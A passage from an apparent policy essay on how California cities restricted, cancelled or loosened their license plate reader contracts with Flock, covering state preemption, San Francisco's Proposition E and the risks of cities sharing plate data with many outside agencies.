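| Albany, 2026 | Let the Flock contract expire and rejected a replacement | Flock and Motorola |

No single city went through all the steps in the table, though from top to bottom they resemble a scale of graduated sanctions. The milder measures mostly restricted police officers and partner agencies, and Flock lost money only when a city stopped buying from it.

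San Diego comes closest to a real escalation. According to the San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report* (2025), the department had shared data with outside agencies in a few serious cases, none involving immigration, and stopped after guidance from the state justice department. In October 2026, a council committee voted unanimously to cancel the Flock contract (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*). The full council still had to agree, and the mayor could veto the decision (Bowen, 2026, *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR*).

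Mountain View moved much faster. The police chief switched off all 30 cameras on 2 February 2026 after losing confidence in Flock, and the council voted unanimously to end the contract 22 days later. Going straight to a shutdown instead of starting with a small penalty was reasonable because the city could not trust the settings that its own rules depended on. Switching the cameras off before the vote also protected drivers immediately and left the final decision to elected councillors.

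Losing one small city probably mattered little to Flock. At Oakland's price of about $3,100 per camera per year, Mountain View's 30 cameras would bring in only $93,000 a year. Many cancellations together could matter more. A San Mateo County Superior Court grand jury report found that local police had improved their control of out-of-state data sharing, mostly because Flock had introduced stricter default settings. Flock may have done this to keep customers, but it also faced lawsuits and questions about state law, so the improvement can't be credited to cancellations alone.

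Ending a contract also takes longer than voting to end it. In El Cerrito, Flock missed the deadline for taking down its cameras, and residents demanded their removal, according to *El Cerrito residents demand removal of Flock surveillance cameras past deadline* (Bailey, 2026). Cancellation also doesn't retrieve records that other agencies have already copied. A contract could address both problems by charging the company for each day removal is late and requiring proof that it has switched the cameras off and deleted its data.

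A city that replaces its supplier may keep the underlying problem. Richmond considered a $12 million contract with another company, according to KQED's *Richmond Could Be the Latest Bay Area City to Leave Flock Safety* (2026), and its police warned that delay could leave them with no working cameras by the end of the year. Albany rejected plate readers altogether, even though its new contract would have meant fewer cameras (Aleksey, *Flock is out*, 2026). Few cities do this because, as Richmond's warning shows, cancelling a tool that detectives rely on hurts the police department as well as the supplier.

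Residents can also go to court. Secure Justice first sued Oakland in 2021, and the city settled in early 2024 by agreeing that police would follow their own rules. Briefly's *Oakland police hit with lawsuit for sharing license plate camera data* reports that the group later sued again, accusing the police of breaking the settlement. A lawsuit can make public logs that a department would prefer not to publish. But the first settlement took more than two years, whereas Valencia's water court could hear a complaint within a week.

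### San Francisco loosens its rules

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. The same ordinance barred departments from using any other surveillance tool until the Board of Supervisors, the city's council, approved a policy for it.

In March 2024, about 54 percent of San Francisco voters supported Proposition E, a ballot measure from then-Mayor London Breed. It allowed the police to use a new surveillance tool for up to a year before bringing a policy to the supervisors, and it relaxed the rules on drones and public cameras.

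Suppose a company offers the police software that searches street footage for a particular type of car. Under the 2019 rule, the supervisors would have had to approve a policy before the first search. Under the 2024 rule, the police could use the software for months and then show the supervisors a list of solved cases. The supervisors would have more evidence, which is a fair argument for the change. But they would also be deciding whether to take away a tool that detectives already relied on, and people whom the software had misidentified might not know to object. Wikipedia's bot trials also produce evidence before final approval, but they are much smaller and follow a public request.

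Far more people voted on Proposition E than took part in the supervisors' decision in 2019, so by Ostrom's third principle, the looser rule was arguably made in a better way. It is also harder to undo, because San Francisco's supervisors generally can't repeal a measure passed by voters unless the measure allows it.

Surveillance cameras also record people who cannot vote. San Francisco began installing about 400 license plate readers in 2024. KQED's *As Bay Area Cities Break Up With Flock, Pushback to Surveillance Mounts* (2026) describes a campaign against them led by Zachary Schwartz, who is 16 and too young to vote. Mayor Daniel Lurie and several supervisors say the cameras have helped reduce crime. The city's contract with Flock comes up for renewal in February 2027.

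### What a higher authority can override

An American city has only the powers its state allows it. In some states, a city council needs the legislature's permission for each type of rule. California gives cities with their own charters, such as Oakland and San Francisco, broad control over municipal affairs, but state law prevails on matters of statewide concern. Valencia's irrigators also ran their own canals, but the crown could intervene.

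California mainly sets a minimum level of protection for license plate data. Its Senate Bill 34, in force since 2016, limits sharing to public agencies within the state. Oakland can add restrictions, but it can't vote to share plate data with police in Texas, much as a community can't vote to remove an AI developer's hard rules. In October 2025 California's attorney general sued the city of El Cajon, whose leaders had chosen to share its plate data with police in other states.

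The state can also work around a city's rules by running its own equipment. KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras* reports that the highway patrol had operated Oakland's existing cameras on the governor's orders. Oakland's ordinance applies to the city's own departments, so the council couldn't require the highway patrol to follow a local use policy. The council could still decide whether Oakland police could search the data from those cameras.

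The federal government has tried to override state and local AI rules more broadly. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. That December, President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and officials to draft a federal law overriding many of them. An executive order can't cancel a city ordinance by itself. Congress has to pass a law that overrides the ordinance, or a court has to find that the ordinance conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution.

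The order also told officials to leave states' own purchase and use of AI out of the proposed law. It doesn't mention cities, but an ordinance about which cameras a police department may buy seems closer to that exception than to the laws on AI companies that the order mainly targeted. In autumn 2026, Californian cities were still restricting and rejecting plate readers, and the legal limits on those cities came mainly from the state. A federal law with a broad definition of AI and no exception for local government could change that.

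### Data that crosses city limits

Oakland gave 68 outside agencies access to its plate data in 2025. If each had an independent 2 percent chance of seriously misusing it in a year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 75 percent (1 − 0.98⁶⁸). With ten agencies, it would be 18 percent. Sharing data with many agencies can therefore be a large risk even if each one is fairly trustworthy.

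Sharing also makes it harder for someone to escape the police by driving to a nearby city. Oakland police stopped a car connected with a shooting in Berkeley and found three guns in it, and they helped catch the driver of a vehicle from a Richmond carjacking. Other agencies' hot lists produced about 30 percent of the alerts from Oakland's cameras.

The choices of neighbouring governments also affect residents. Albany has no Flock contract, but it lies in Alameda County, whose supervisors voted 3 to 2 to extend theirs (KTVU's *Alameda County supervisors OK Flock extension* (2026)). Albany's council can't stop the county's cameras from recording its residents when they drive past, even if it removes the cameras from its own streets.

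The searches San Francisco discovered went to between 531 and 763 other agencies at the same time. San Francisco could close its own network to NCRIC, but each of the other agencies had to find out about the searches and decide for itself whether to do the same. A city that conducts an audit pays its full cost, while other cities also benefit if it exposes a bad partner. Each city therefore has a reason to leave the work to others, a problem similar to the one Hardin's herders faced.

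Under nested governance, each city could decide whether to have cameras, how long to keep the records and which crimes justify a search. A state or regional body could set common rules for sharing, examine every agency's logs together, and suspend an agency from all the networks at once. NCRIC is itself a regional body, so the body overseeing this system would also need to be independent of the agencies doing the searching.

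It would also need the power to enforce its findings. In 2019 California's state auditor examined four agencies that used license plate readers and found serious weaknesses. Years later, San Mateo County's grand jury found many of the same weaknesses among the county's local police agencies. Most of these agencies could not document how they decided which other California agencies to trust with their data.
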